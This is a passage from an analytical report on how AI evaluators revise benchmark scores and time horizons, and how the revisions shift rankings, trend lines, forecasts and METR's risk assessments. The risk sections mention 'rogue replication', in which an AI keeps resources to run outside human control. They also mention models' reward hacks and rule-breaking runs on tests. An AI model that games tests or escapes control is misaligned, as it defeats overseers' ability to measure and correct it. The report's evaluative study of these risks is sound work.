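C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%.

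A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild, deliberate penalty added. The original study had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Many models have few tests in common, so comparing them depends on other models that link their tests.

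A new benchmark can reverse the order of two old models that never take it. Suppose all slopes are 1, model A has scored 50% on benchmark X, and model B has scored 50% on benchmark Y. Both have also passed several tests that are too easy to distinguish them. Their order therefore depends entirely on whether X or Y is harder.

At first, only one other model in the index has taken both X and Y. It scored 60% on X and 50% on Y, which correspond to log-odds of 0.4 and 0. Y therefore appears to be 0.4 units harder than X, and B ranks 0.4 units above A.

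A fourth model has also taken X and Y, but it has only three benchmark scores, and Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four. When a new benchmark gives it a fourth score, its old results of 40% on X and 60% on Y count for the first time. They suggest that Y is 0.8 units easier than X. The best fit is a compromise in which Y is about 0.2 units easier. Model A now ranks above model B, although neither has a new result.

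A reversal like this is less likely when many models link the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues varied the minimum number of scores required and got very similar results. But gaps between leading models can be small, and the top ten models in their results were all within about 0.2 units of one another.

Refitting can also stretch the scale. Capability has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. Suppose their estimated capabilities are 1.8 and 2.6, and a newer model's is 3.4. The newer model is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it gets an index of 170. If new data raise the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 1.9, the same 20 points cover a smaller gap, and the newer model's index becomes 173.

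### The rules for what enters the index

Epoch AI's rules for preparing the data also affect old scores. It uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across all tested settings, such as different levels of reasoning effort. This suits an index of what models can do at their best, but it means that testing an old model at another setting can raise its benchmark score but never lower it.

The rule also favors models tested at several settings, because the best result is partly luck. If a model is equally good at four settings and each result has a standard error of three percentage points, the best of the four will be about three points too high on average, while the result from a model tested at only one setting has no such bias.

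Another rule corrects for errors in FrontierMath. With a logistic curve, a very capable model's expected score approaches 100%, which was impossible to reach while many of the answer keys were wrong. Epoch AI therefore treats 43% of the old problems in Tiers 1–3 and 40% of those in Tier 4 as faulty and rescales the old scores to match. GPT-5.5 Pro's old score of 52.4% on Tiers 1–3 becomes 92%.

If a model has results on both versions of FrontierMath, Epoch AI uses only those from the new version. For GPT-5.5 Pro, this changes the Tiers 1–3 score from the adjusted 92% to 87.7% and the Tier 4 score from an adjusted 66% to 78%. Models that Epoch AI has not re-run keep their adjusted old scores. The index treats the two versions as separate benchmarks, so it can estimate a different difficulty for each.

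METR's time horizons are also among the 59 benchmarks, so a correction like the one in March can change the ECI once Epoch AI updates its copy of the data. Because the ECI includes METR's data, agreement between the ECI and METR's trend is not fully independent evidence about the pace of progress.

Rankings can stay almost fixed while the distances between models change a lot. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar index from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast AI prices were falling at a given level of quality. Zhu then removed benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning models may have seen the questions in training. The old and new rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.998. But the estimated annual change in prices moved by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the headline decline of 0.73.

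### An index that replaces its tests

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, uses a simpler method. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of a model's scores on a fixed set of tests. The average is easy to reproduce and doesn't change when a new model is added, but it changes abruptly when the company changes the tests or their weights. The version history in the company's methodology lists nine versions in 2026.

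| Version | Introduced | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | Replaced three tests |
| 4.1 | June | Harder agent tests and more weight on them; dropped one test |
| 4.1.1 | August | New AI graders for three tests; update to a fourth |
| 4.2 | September | Added two tests and dropped one; corrected answer keys |
| 4.3 | September | Replaced two tests |
| 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 | September | New AI judges, then a new formula for ratings |
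| 5.0 | October | Added two tests, upgraded three and dropped three |
| 5.0.1 | November | Regraded one physics test |

By October, six of the ten tests from January had been dropped and the other four replaced with newer or harder versions, mainly because of saturation. According to VentureBeat, version 4.0 was deliberately recalibrated to leave room for improvement.

The next table shows how the same models scored before and after two of these changes. The version 3.0 scores come from Aigazine, and the version 4.0 scores for the same three models come from The Decoder's report on the new version. For the June change, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* recorded the old scores on 7 June, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published the new ones nine days later.

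| Model | Versions | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 73 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 to 4.0 | 73 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 70 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 61.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 60.2 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 to 4.1 | 57.2 | 46 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 54.7 | 44 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 4.0 to 4.1 | 53.8 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.0 to 4.1 | 51.5 | 44 |

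In January, Claude Opus 4.5 moved from three points behind Gemini 3 Pro to one point ahead. In June, MiMo-V2.5-Pro went from about two points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro to two points behind. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed third among these six models, but its distance from first place grew from four points to ten. The new weights helped developers whose models are better at long agent tasks.

Version 5.0 had an even larger effect on the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Under version 4.3, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader. Under version 5.0, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

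Two of the tests account for more than half of that gap. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a new test of scientific research, Kimi scored 34% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%. The test has a weight of 15%, so it adds almost four points to the gap. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of expert-level questions with a weight of 10%, Kimi scored 37% and Claude 68%, which adds another three. Yet Kimi led every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. The size of the gap depends heavily on which tests the index includes.

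### Which older models get new scores

When only the grading changes, Artificial Analysis can apply the correction to every model. In August, it switched three tests to a new AI grader, chosen for its agreement with human judgement, and updated all its published results (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points. In September, the company raised the time limit for programs on a coding test from 60 seconds to 300, because correct but slow code had been failing, and regraded that test too.

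An evaluator may have to change its method even if it is satisfied with the old one, because developers can withdraw the AI graders it uses. Artificial Analysis had to replace two graders during version 4.0 for this reason.

New tests require re-runs, and many older models don't get them quickly. GLM-4.7 led the open-weight ranking in January with 42, but Raschka's *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures*, an online gallery of open-weight models, listed its total as 17.4 on 17 October. The gallery had results for only one of the index's four categories, so the new total may have been an estimate.

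Even estimates were scarce after the move to version 5.0. The gallery contained 87 models with a page on Artificial Analysis's site, but on 2 November, six days after the launch, Raschka found version 5.0 totals for only 15 of them. The gallery keeps old and new totals in separate fields and marks missing ones as unavailable, so an old score can't appear in a new ranking.

Artificial Analysis also freezes one part of its index. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, uses Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess, and can shift whenever a new model joins. The company records a model's rating when it adds the model to the index and converts it to a score with (Elo − 500)/2000. If the rating later moves by 100 points, the published Elo changes but the index doesn't. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so updating the score would move the index by 0.75 points.

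In September, Artificial Analysis recalculated these ratings without running any model again, switching to a formula that allows for some judges being more reliable than others. The ratings shifted, but their order stayed largely the same.

Artificial Analysis (2026) said in September that it had held back updates to keep its Intelligence Index stable during several major model launches. It decided to make changes then because models were improving so quickly. With version 5.0, it launched a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale, so that it could change the Intelligence Index's tests as models improve.

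## How far rankings and trend lines moved

Evaluators measure scores in minutes, problems solved or index points, so this section compares revisions by percentage change and ranking. The table below includes Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the old and new orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed.

METR published old and new horizons for seven models in January, and the order of the seven did not change. Wikipedia's *METR* article, which copies scores from METR's website, lists both horizons for eight more models and a new horizon for Claude Opus 4.1. METR had published an old horizon for Opus 4.1, so the comparison can cover 16 models.

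| Revision | Systems | Median change | Largest change | Rank correlation | Pairs that swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026, models in the announcement | 7 | 29% | −57% | 1 | 0 of 21 |
| METR, January 2026, extended set | 16 | 33% | −57% | 0.98 | 3 or 4 of 120 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, June 2026 | 3 | 97% | +105% | 0.5 | 1 of 3 |
| Intelligence Index, 3.0 to 4.0 | 3 | 32% | −34% | 0 | 1 of 3 |
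| Intelligence Index, 4.0 to 4.1 | 6 | 17% | −22% | 0.90 | 1 of 15 |

The low correlations for FrontierMath and for version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index are each based on only three closely matched models, so a single swap in rank has a large effect. METR's 16 models give a better idea of how a revision affects a long list.

In METR's series, GPT-4 Turbo's time horizon fell from 7 minutes to 3, which put it behind Claude 3 Opus and the March 2023 version of GPT-4. OpenAI's o3 rose from 94 minutes to 121 and overtook Claude Opus 4.1, which fell from 114 to 101. Claude 3 Opus may also have overtaken the November 2023 version of GPT-4, but Wikipedia rounds both new horizons to 4 minutes.

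The correlation of 0.98 is high mainly because the models' horizons are so far apart. The longest of the 16 old horizons was 54 times the shortest, and a typical change of a third is too small to reorder models that far apart. Among the five models released up to May 2024, which had old horizons of 5.4 to 9.2 minutes, the correlation is only 0.5 to 0.7, depending on how the rounded scores are ranked.

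METR's choice of models to re-run also made the ranking less likely to change. Most had been the best available when they came out, so each had already scored above its predecessors. Weaker models had closer scores. Six models released between April and August 2025 had old horizons between 75 and 114 minutes: Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Only Claude Opus 4, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 have new horizons. Among these three, one pair swapped places and another became tied. New scores for the other three models would probably have produced more swaps.

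Even the leader changed at the 80% success level. On the old suite, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% time horizon of 32 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had 27. On the new suite, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 42 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 41. Claude Opus 4 and o3 were tied at 21 minutes on the old suite, but on the new one o3 rose to 24 and Claude Opus 4 fell to 17.

One of the time-horizon paper's main authors warned in METR's January note that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The median change of 33% supports this, since two models whose horizons differ by less than that could easily change places at the next revision.

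### Why the slope moved when the order held

A trend line's slope depends on the distances between models as well as their order. Let each model's shift be the change in the base-2 logarithm of its horizon, so that a shift of 1 means the revision doubled the horizon. For a straight line fitted by ordinary least squares,

change in slope = Cov(date, shift) / Var(date).

The covariance is positive when later models shift upwards more than earlier ones, and the variance measures how widely the release dates are spread. If every model shifts by the same amount, the covariance is zero, and neither the slope nor the ranking changes.

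METR found a nearly uniform shift when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Reviewers identified seven broken or ambiguous tasks. Excluding them raised the model's time horizon by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, and METR found that GPT-5's rose by the same proportion. The faulty tasks had lowered both models' scores without affecting the comparison between them.

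Of the 16 models in the January revision, all nine released before 2025 moved down, and six of the seven released since then moved up. The correlation between a model's release date and its shift is about 0.8.

Comparing two models is enough to show the effect on the slope. GPT-5 came out 640 days after the November 2023 version of GPT-4, according to the release dates in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026).

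| | GPT-4 (November 2023) | GPT-5 | Doublings between them | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old horizon | 8.5 minutes | 138 minutes | 4.02 | 159 days |
| New horizon | 3.6 minutes | 214 minutes | 5.89 | 109 days |
| Shift | −1.24 | +0.63 | +1.87 | |

With two points, the formula reduces to the difference in shifts divided by the difference in dates, which gives 1.87 extra doublings in 640 days, or about 1.1 a year. GPT-4's fall accounts for two-thirds of the change. The doubling time drops by almost a third, although GPT-5 was far ahead under both methods.

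Fitting a line to all 16 models gives a smaller change, with the doubling time falling from about 154 days to 123. This 20% drop is close to the one METR found for leading models since 2023. The revision roughly stretched the scores on a logarithmic scale, moving weak models down and strong ones up, so most of the ranking stayed the same.

AISI's larger token budget also steepened its trend, because newer models gained most. If correcting FrontierMath's answer keys instead raises every score by the same factor, the trend line becomes steeper on an ordinary percentage scale but keeps its slope on a logarithmic scale.

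### Successive scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4

METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, then raised it to 3 hours 34 minutes in January 2026 using its new suite. METR says its March correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That puts GPT-5 between 2 hours 51 minutes and 3 hours 34 minutes, which is 25% to 56% above its original score.

These versions are easy to mix up. In May, the Q&A section of METR's page still used the original 2 hours 17 minutes to explain what a time horizon means. A March copy of the Wikipedia table listed GPT-5's January score beside the corrected 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 3.4 times GPT-5's in that table, but 4.1 times when both scores are uncorrected.

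OpenAI's o3 has also had three published time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a revised version of the original time-horizon paper, gives about 110 minutes. METR's January list gives 94 minutes for the old suite and 121 for the new one.

Fitting a different curve can change GPT-5's time horizon much more. Gulyas refitted METR's data with isotonic regression, which requires only that the success rate never rises as tasks get longer. The refit gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 1.8 hours, roughly half METR's January figure, and places Claude Opus 4 slightly ahead of o3, reversing METR's order.

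GPT-5.4's score depends more on how rule-breaking runs are counted than on the shape of the curve. The standard rule puts the model well behind Claude Opus 4.6, as gentic.news reported. Counting those runs as successes raises its horizon from about 5.7 hours to 13 and puts it in first place, if Claude Opus 4.6's score stays the same.

GPT-5.4's rank under the standard rule is also uncertain. Wikipedia's table lists horizons of about 6.5 hours for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, but these figures seem to predate the March correction. Reducing them by up to 20% gives 5.2 to 6.5 hours, so GPT-5.4 could rank above or below both predecessors.

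### What the confidence intervals can show

METR's case for robustness is that most revised scores stayed within their original intervals. Its March tests of other statistical choices had a similar result. The original interval for GPT-5's horizon ran from about one hour to almost five, so a change to 3.6 hours shouldn't have surprised readers who took the intervals seriously.

But some of the intervals are so wide that almost any revised score would fall inside them. Claude Opus 4.5's original interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. METR could have cut the model's score by more than half or quadrupled it, and the new score would still have been in that range.

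Checking whether each model's new score falls inside its old confidence interval does not show whether the trend has changed. The time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that of GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214. Both new scores are inside the old intervals, but the doubling time calculated from these two models, released 877 days apart, fell from 188 days to 148.

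Comparisons between models should be more precise than the individual scores, because the models attempt the same tasks. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR noted that the errors in different measurements are highly correlated. Each model's uncertainty interval includes this shared error, but the error largely cancels in comparisons between models. Even a revision that is small relative to those intervals can therefore matter for a ranking or the slope of a trend line.

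The large overlap between METR's old and new suites also makes the revised scores look more stable. Epoch AI initially recalculated FrontierMath scores for "a selection of notable models", according to posts reproduced in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Epoch AI's finding that rankings stayed broadly similar is therefore little evidence about models outside that selection.

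The better argument for METR's broad trend is the size of the growth it measures. Among the 16 models, the strongest model's horizon was 54 times the weakest's before the revision and over 90 times after it, while the largest change to any one model's horizon was a factor of about 2.4. Revisions of that size can't explain the broad trend, but they could explain a 20% difference in doubling time or a narrow lead between two models.

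### The seven-month doubling and the acceleration

The original claim that horizons doubled about every seven months still held as an average over 2019 to 2025. METR's January estimate was 196 days, or about six and a half months, with both the old scores and the stitched series. The slope formula explains this stability. Adding GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the 16 models makes the variance of the release dates almost six times as large and more than halves the covariance between dates and shifts. A line through these 19 models gives a doubling time of about 194 days before the revision and 190 after it.

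Part of this stability comes from leaving the three earliest scores unchanged. If all three had fallen by 57%, as the score for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 did, the doubling time would have dropped to about 170 days. The claimed doubling time would then have been between five and six months instead of seven, but horizons would still have grown exponentially.

METR's January note argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. The 19-model trend line gives a doubling time of 178 days with the half-second horizon and 199 days with the three-second one. That 11% difference is modest for a sixfold change in a score, but it is larger than the change the whole January revision made to the same line.

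The revision strengthened the claim that growth had accelerated. Kwa and colleagues suggested in March 2025 that recent data might predict the future better than the long-run trend, but they had few recent models. In METR's original series, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, just below the paper's long-run estimate of 212 days. The revised interval is 107 to 161 days, which puts its upper end 51 days below that estimate.

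The main threat to this conclusion is a systematic error in the lengths of the longest tasks, a problem METR researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out.

The error would remove the acceleration completely only if METR had overstated the newest models' horizons about sevenfold relative to GPT-4's. Between March 2023 and November 2025, a doubling time of 131 days produces about 7.5 doublings, while the original 212 days (seven months) produces about 4.7. ErnestScribbler calculated an error of a factor of 2.3. If an error of that size grew steadily from zero for GPT-4 to its full size for the newest models, correcting it would lengthen the doubling time to about 156 days, still much shorter than the original 212.

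The choice of curve makes less difference. With METR's type of curve, Gulyas found a doubling time of 121 days for 18 models released between March 2023 and December 2025. Isotonic regression gave 130 days, even though it halved GPT-5's horizon. It also predicted held-out results better in Gulyas's test, with an 8% lower squared error, but a logistic curve did better in METR's stricter test, which held out whole families of tasks. Both analyses use the same tasks and human times, so neither would reveal an error in those.

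### Forecasts built on the series

Based on its long-run trend, the original paper also forecast that AI systems would be able to complete tasks that take people a month (167 working hours) in 2030. Kwa and colleagues noted that using only 2024 and 2025 data would bring the date forward by about two and a half years.

The dates below are when a model would reach a 50% horizon of 167 hours if each trend continued from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon. They show how much the January revision affects the forecast.

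| Trend used | With the old scores | With the new scores |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | August 2028 | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | March 2028 | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | June 2027 | February 2027 |

The revision makes the forecast at most six months earlier, while the choice of period changes it by well over a year. Even the slowest trend now gives a date before 2030, because Claude Opus 4.5 was already well above the long-run line.

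The original trend underestimated growth over the following year, whichever version of the scores one uses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. At a doubling time of 212 days, that would grow to a little over three hours by February 2026. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours, and the lowest of its alternative estimates was more than five hours.

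Extending the trend since 2019 to the end of 2026 gives 20 hours with the old scores and 22 with the new ones. The trend since 2023 gives 26 and 45 hours, and the trend since 2024 gives 62 and 124. Faisal reported that GPT-6 Astra reached about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, which is closest to the new trend since 2023. The old trend for the same period gives a forecast about a third too low. The new trend's close match may be partly luck, because METR had changed its tasks again by then.

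Changing the suite also makes individual forecasts harder to judge. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would be 24 hours and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra's score would be close to the 40-hour figure if the November suite used the same scale as the January one.

Longer forecasts depend more on assumptions about future growth than on past revisions. The AI Futures timelines model, which uses time horizons to predict when AI will automate coding, includes a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. According to METR's January note, changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. By comparison, METR's January revision moved the forecast for month-long tasks by only a few months.

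### Risk conclusions for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR also used time horizons to judge whether OpenAI's models were close to being dangerous. It considered the risk that AI would speed up AI research more than tenfold and the risk of "rogue replication", in which an AI system obtains and keeps the resources to run without human control.

For GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development was unlikely to create either risk. It defined "incremental" as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. GPT-5's horizon was 1.5 times o3's on the old suite and 1.8 times on the new one. Another improvement by the same ratio would reach about 3.4 hours with the old scores and 6.3 hours with the new ones, so the revision nearly doubled the horizon covered by METR's conclusion.

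GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was well within that limit under either version. Its horizon was 18% longer than GPT-5's when METR first tested it and 11% longer on the new suite. METR said in its report on the model that it would define future assessments by inputs such as calendar time, because defining a safe improvement by its size is circular.

METR therefore projected six months ahead in the same report. It resampled its data thousands of times to get a range of plausible horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and growth rates for OpenAI's models. It then extended each combination forward, assuming that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release. Its worst case, the 97.5th percentile of the results, was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most reasonable versions of this calculation would stay below 20 hours, which it still considered too low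 to pose either risk.

The January revision removed most of that margin. It raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score from the report's 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 57 minutes, an increase of 46%. (METR's January list gives the old score as 2 hours 53 minutes, which makes the increase 37%.) Raising the worst case by these percentages gives 18 to 20 hours. If OpenAI's growth rate also rose as much as the trend since 2023 did, the worst case becomes 23 to 25 hours, above METR's limit. These figures are rough because a full recalculation would also change the width of the intervals.

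METR had partly anticipated such a change. It had tested the effect of the seven faulty tasks, and had also tested counting the model's reward hacks as successes, which raised the horizon to about 3 hours 48 minutes. Making both changes gave 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours, and METR still found this far from concerning. The revised score of 3 hours 57 minutes is below that estimate. This is better evidence for METR's conclusion about the model itself than the new score being inside the old interval, because METR had checked whether a higher score would change its judgement.

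The forecast for OpenAI's models also held. GPT-5.4 had a horizon of about 5.7 hours in April 2026, less than half the forecast's worst case, even though the new suite tended to give recent models higher scores. Counting its rule-breaking runs as successes would have raised its horizon to about 13 hours, just under the worst case. In June, after the six-month forecast period ended, GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours under METR's standard rule.

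METR's conclusion also relied on arguments that did not depend on the scores. It reasoned that a tenfold speedup would require almost complete automation, because reviewing an AI system's code can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. It also noted that AI agents did worse in messy real settings than in its tests. For example, agents that could solve hour-long coding problems made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

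Reliability also improved more slowly than METR had assumed. METR expected a model's 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, but Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only a tenth as long. At the same ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would reach 80% success only on tasks of about two hours, which makes near-complete automation less likely at that level.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research or reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on evidence other than the disputed time horizon, so the conclusion did not depend on how METR scored the rule-breaking runs.

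The 20-hour limit can't support the same conclusion for the strongest models of late 2026. Faisal reports a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which is twice that limit. Even if the November suite overstated horizons by 40%, the model's horizon would still exceed 20 hours.

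## How a revision should be reported

Someone who cited GPT-5's original time horizon in 2025 should be able to find out that METR has changed it, by how much and why. METR, Epoch AI and AISI each publish some of this information, but old scores often stay in use with no sign that they are out of date.

### What evaluators publish now

METR's page of current horizons lets readers switch between Time Horizon 1.1 and the original series, which covers models from 2019 to November 2025. METR also links there to its raw data and analysis code, and keeps a dated list of updates. METR coloured the three stitched points differently on the chart in its January announcement to show that they came from the old method.

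METR's March correction is harder to trace because METR used the label "1.1" for the scores published both before and after 3 March. A reader who finds Claude Opus 4.6's horizon given as 14.5 hours in one place and 12 in another can't tell from the label which is out of date. The page also has no separate series for the uncorrected scores, although METR's 20 March explanation includes a chart comparing the two fits for every model.

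Epoch AI gives its benchmarks version numbers and changelogs, and it keeps the old FrontierMath pages online. Readers can't tell from the version numbers alone whether scores changed. On 22 January 2026, Epoch AI moved FrontierMath from version 1.1.2 to 1.1.3 because it had updated some supporting software. The next day it moved to 1.1.4, which changed the Tier 4 scores of several models.

A benchmark's version number may not show whether a revision affects existing scores. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes a numbering system for a benchmark of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. A "minor" version adds tasks without affecting existing results, and a "patch" fixes bugs or updates documentation. But fixing a bug in a grader can change scores more than adding tasks does. The changelog for SWE-bench Verified is more helpful because Epoch AI states in each entry whether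 it expects existing scores to change.

*AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI models' knowledge of Australian clinical policy, states that a score is comparable only with scores from the same version, or from a later version that only added models. Its release table shows how many models each version covers and which questions changed.

AISI states the token budget beside its time horizons. In July, it added that if performance was still rising when the budget ran out, the score is only a lower bound. This wording makes later revisions less confusing. If AISI tests the same model with 50 million tokens and finds a longer horizon, "at least two hours with 2.5 million tokens" is still true, while "two hours" looks like a mistake.

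Evaluators can also warn readers about problems with published scores before new scores are ready. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath in May, a month before it released the corrected version. Without the warning, people would have spent that month citing scores that Epoch AI already believed were wrong.

### Old scores that stay in use

Epoch AI increased FrontierMath's token budget and rebuilt its SWE-bench software, but its changelogs don't list the models it re-ran after either change. Readers have to work out from other records which method produced a particular score.

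Evaluators' own pages can contain outdated figures, as METR's Q&A did for GPT-5. Epoch AI says on its archived FrontierMath page that it removed Gemini 2.5 Pro from a table of runs affected by technical errors, because a later run had no such problems. But the table still lists the model with its old score of 10%. Papers and developers' safety reports are even more likely to go out of date, because their scores don't change when the evaluator updates its website.

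Sometimes an evaluator acknowledges an error but leaves the score unchanged. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares AI agents on several benchmarks. On a test of airline customer service, HAL's general-purpose agent scored 13 percentage points lower than an agent built for that test. The benchmark's grader ran only when a conversation ended in certain ways, and the general-purpose agent often ended its conversations differently. As a result, the grader examined only 51% of that agent's conversations, and HAL recorded the rest as failures.

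When Liu graded the missing conversations from the stored records, the general agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap between the two agents disappeared. Liu also found that HAL's cost figures were exactly twice the true amount in 70 of 134 runs. For example, one run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. The software had counted some calls to the model twice.

HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and put notes on the leaderboard. In one note, they describe the general agent's scores as lower bounds that readers shouldn't compare directly with the other agent's. This is a quick and honest response, but the scores and costs were still unchanged in early November, so anyone who copies them into a spreadsheet gets the uncorrected numbers without the notes.

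### Overwrite, freeze or bridge

An evaluator can overwrite the old score with the new one. This makes sense when the old score was wrong, for example because the answer key had errors, and it gives readers one current number for each model. But readers can no longer check a claim based on the old number unless the evaluator has kept a copy.

Overwriting a withdrawn model's score works if the evaluator can regrade its stored answers or refit its results. In October 2026, *AusClinBench* corrected one answer key and regraded the stored answers of all 28 models without re-running any of them. For some other results, the prompts had included the rule being tested, so the stored answers couldn't be used. The benchmark now lists those results as unmeasured, which is better than leaving wrong values in place or guessing new ones.

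Regrading can introduce new errors. Liu tested this on τ²-bench, another benchmark of customer-service agents, by applying newer grading software to old records. The software misread four files of telecom tasks and rebuilt the simulated environment without the customer's tools. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points, but the software reported no error. An evaluator that has not overwritten the old scores can catch such failures by first checking that it can reproduce the published score from the stored records, then looking at every task whose result changes.

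Another policy is to freeze the old scores and start a new series. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, never edits a published release. If a task needs correcting, the maintainers create a new release with its own record of the tasks, code, websites and system images. Readers should compare results only within one release. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which tests whether software can detect harmful add-ons for AI agents, has a similar policy. Corrections to its documentation don't affect comparisons, but revised labels require a new release.

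Freezing old scores prevents silent changes to old claims and keeps scores from different methods separate. A withdrawn model keeps its old score and can still be compared with other models from its time. But it never appears in the new series, so the trend line has to restart with few points. The old series also keeps its errors and needs a prominent warning if they are serious.

The third policy is to keep both series and connect them with a bridge test, as METR did when it changed its software. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes running a common set of "anchor" models under both methods, on the same tasks where possible. If all the scores shift by about the same amount and the ranking is stable, the evaluator can present the two versions as a linked series. If not, it should treat them as separate.

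METR's January revision would fail this test, because the size and direction of the shifts depended on the models' age. By that test, METR shouldn't have combined old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new scores for later models, except as a labelled check on the long-run trend. Its earlier removal of seven faulty tasks might pass, because the scores of both models METR checked rose by the same proportion.

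A bridge test also needs more than one model. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4's score on a benchmark of office tasks rose from 49% to 57% after corrections to the benchmark. This is a good reason not to compare scores from 2024 and 2026, but one model's change isn't enough to convert other models' scores. An old score of 80% would become 88% if the corrections add eight points to every score, but 93% if they multiply every score by the same factor.

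A bridge test costs more than either of the other policies. For a withdrawn model, the evaluator can at best estimate what the new score would have been.

How evaluators report a revision should depend on what kind of change they made. METR was right to overwrite its scores in March because it was correcting a mistake, but it should also have archived the old ones under a separate version number. Scores obtained with a larger token budget measure something different, so they need a new series. In January, METR repaired faulty tasks and also changed the mix of difficulty, which makes a bridge test especially valuable.

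### Keeping dated versions, as GDP statisticians do

Economic statisticians routinely revise published figures. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) normally estimates each quarter's gross domestic product (GDP) three times, roughly one, two and three months after the quarter ends. It revises its figures for recent years annually and makes larger changes of method about every five years. The BEA announces these updates in advance and publishes studies of how large its past revisions have been.

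Researchers call the set of figures available on a given date a vintage. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps an archive of vintages called ALFRED. Vintages matter when judging past decisions. Until July 2002, for example, official figures showed US GDP falling in only one quarter of 2001, but that month's annual revision showed it falling in three. It would be unfair to criticise an economist for missing a decline that was not yet in the data.

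Readers should judge an AI forecast or risk assessment against the scores available when it was written. For METR's 2025 risk assessment of GPT-5, that means the August 2025 estimate of the model's time horizon, though anyone using the assessment's conclusion today needs the latest estimate. An archive would need to list only the model, the score, the method version, and the dates when that score was current. METR's public data on its two series provides part of this record, but readers also need the scores from between January and March.

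Changes of definition have precedents too. In 2013 the BEA began to count spending on research and development as investment, and it recalculated GDP back to 1929. The revision raised the level of GDP in 2012 by 3.6%, but changed average annual growth since 1929 by only about 0.1 percentage points. If the BEA had applied the new definition only to recent years, it would have created an artificial jump in growth. A series that joins AI scores from old and new methods carries the same risk.

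Statisticians can often recalculate an old year's GDP from surviving records, but an AI evaluator with new tasks needs access to the old model to rescore it. AI evaluators revise scores mainly because they have changed their tests, whereas many GDP revisions come from more complete data about the same economy. The size of an AI evaluator's past revisions is therefore a weaker guide to the size of its next one.

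### Linking old and new tests with anchor questions

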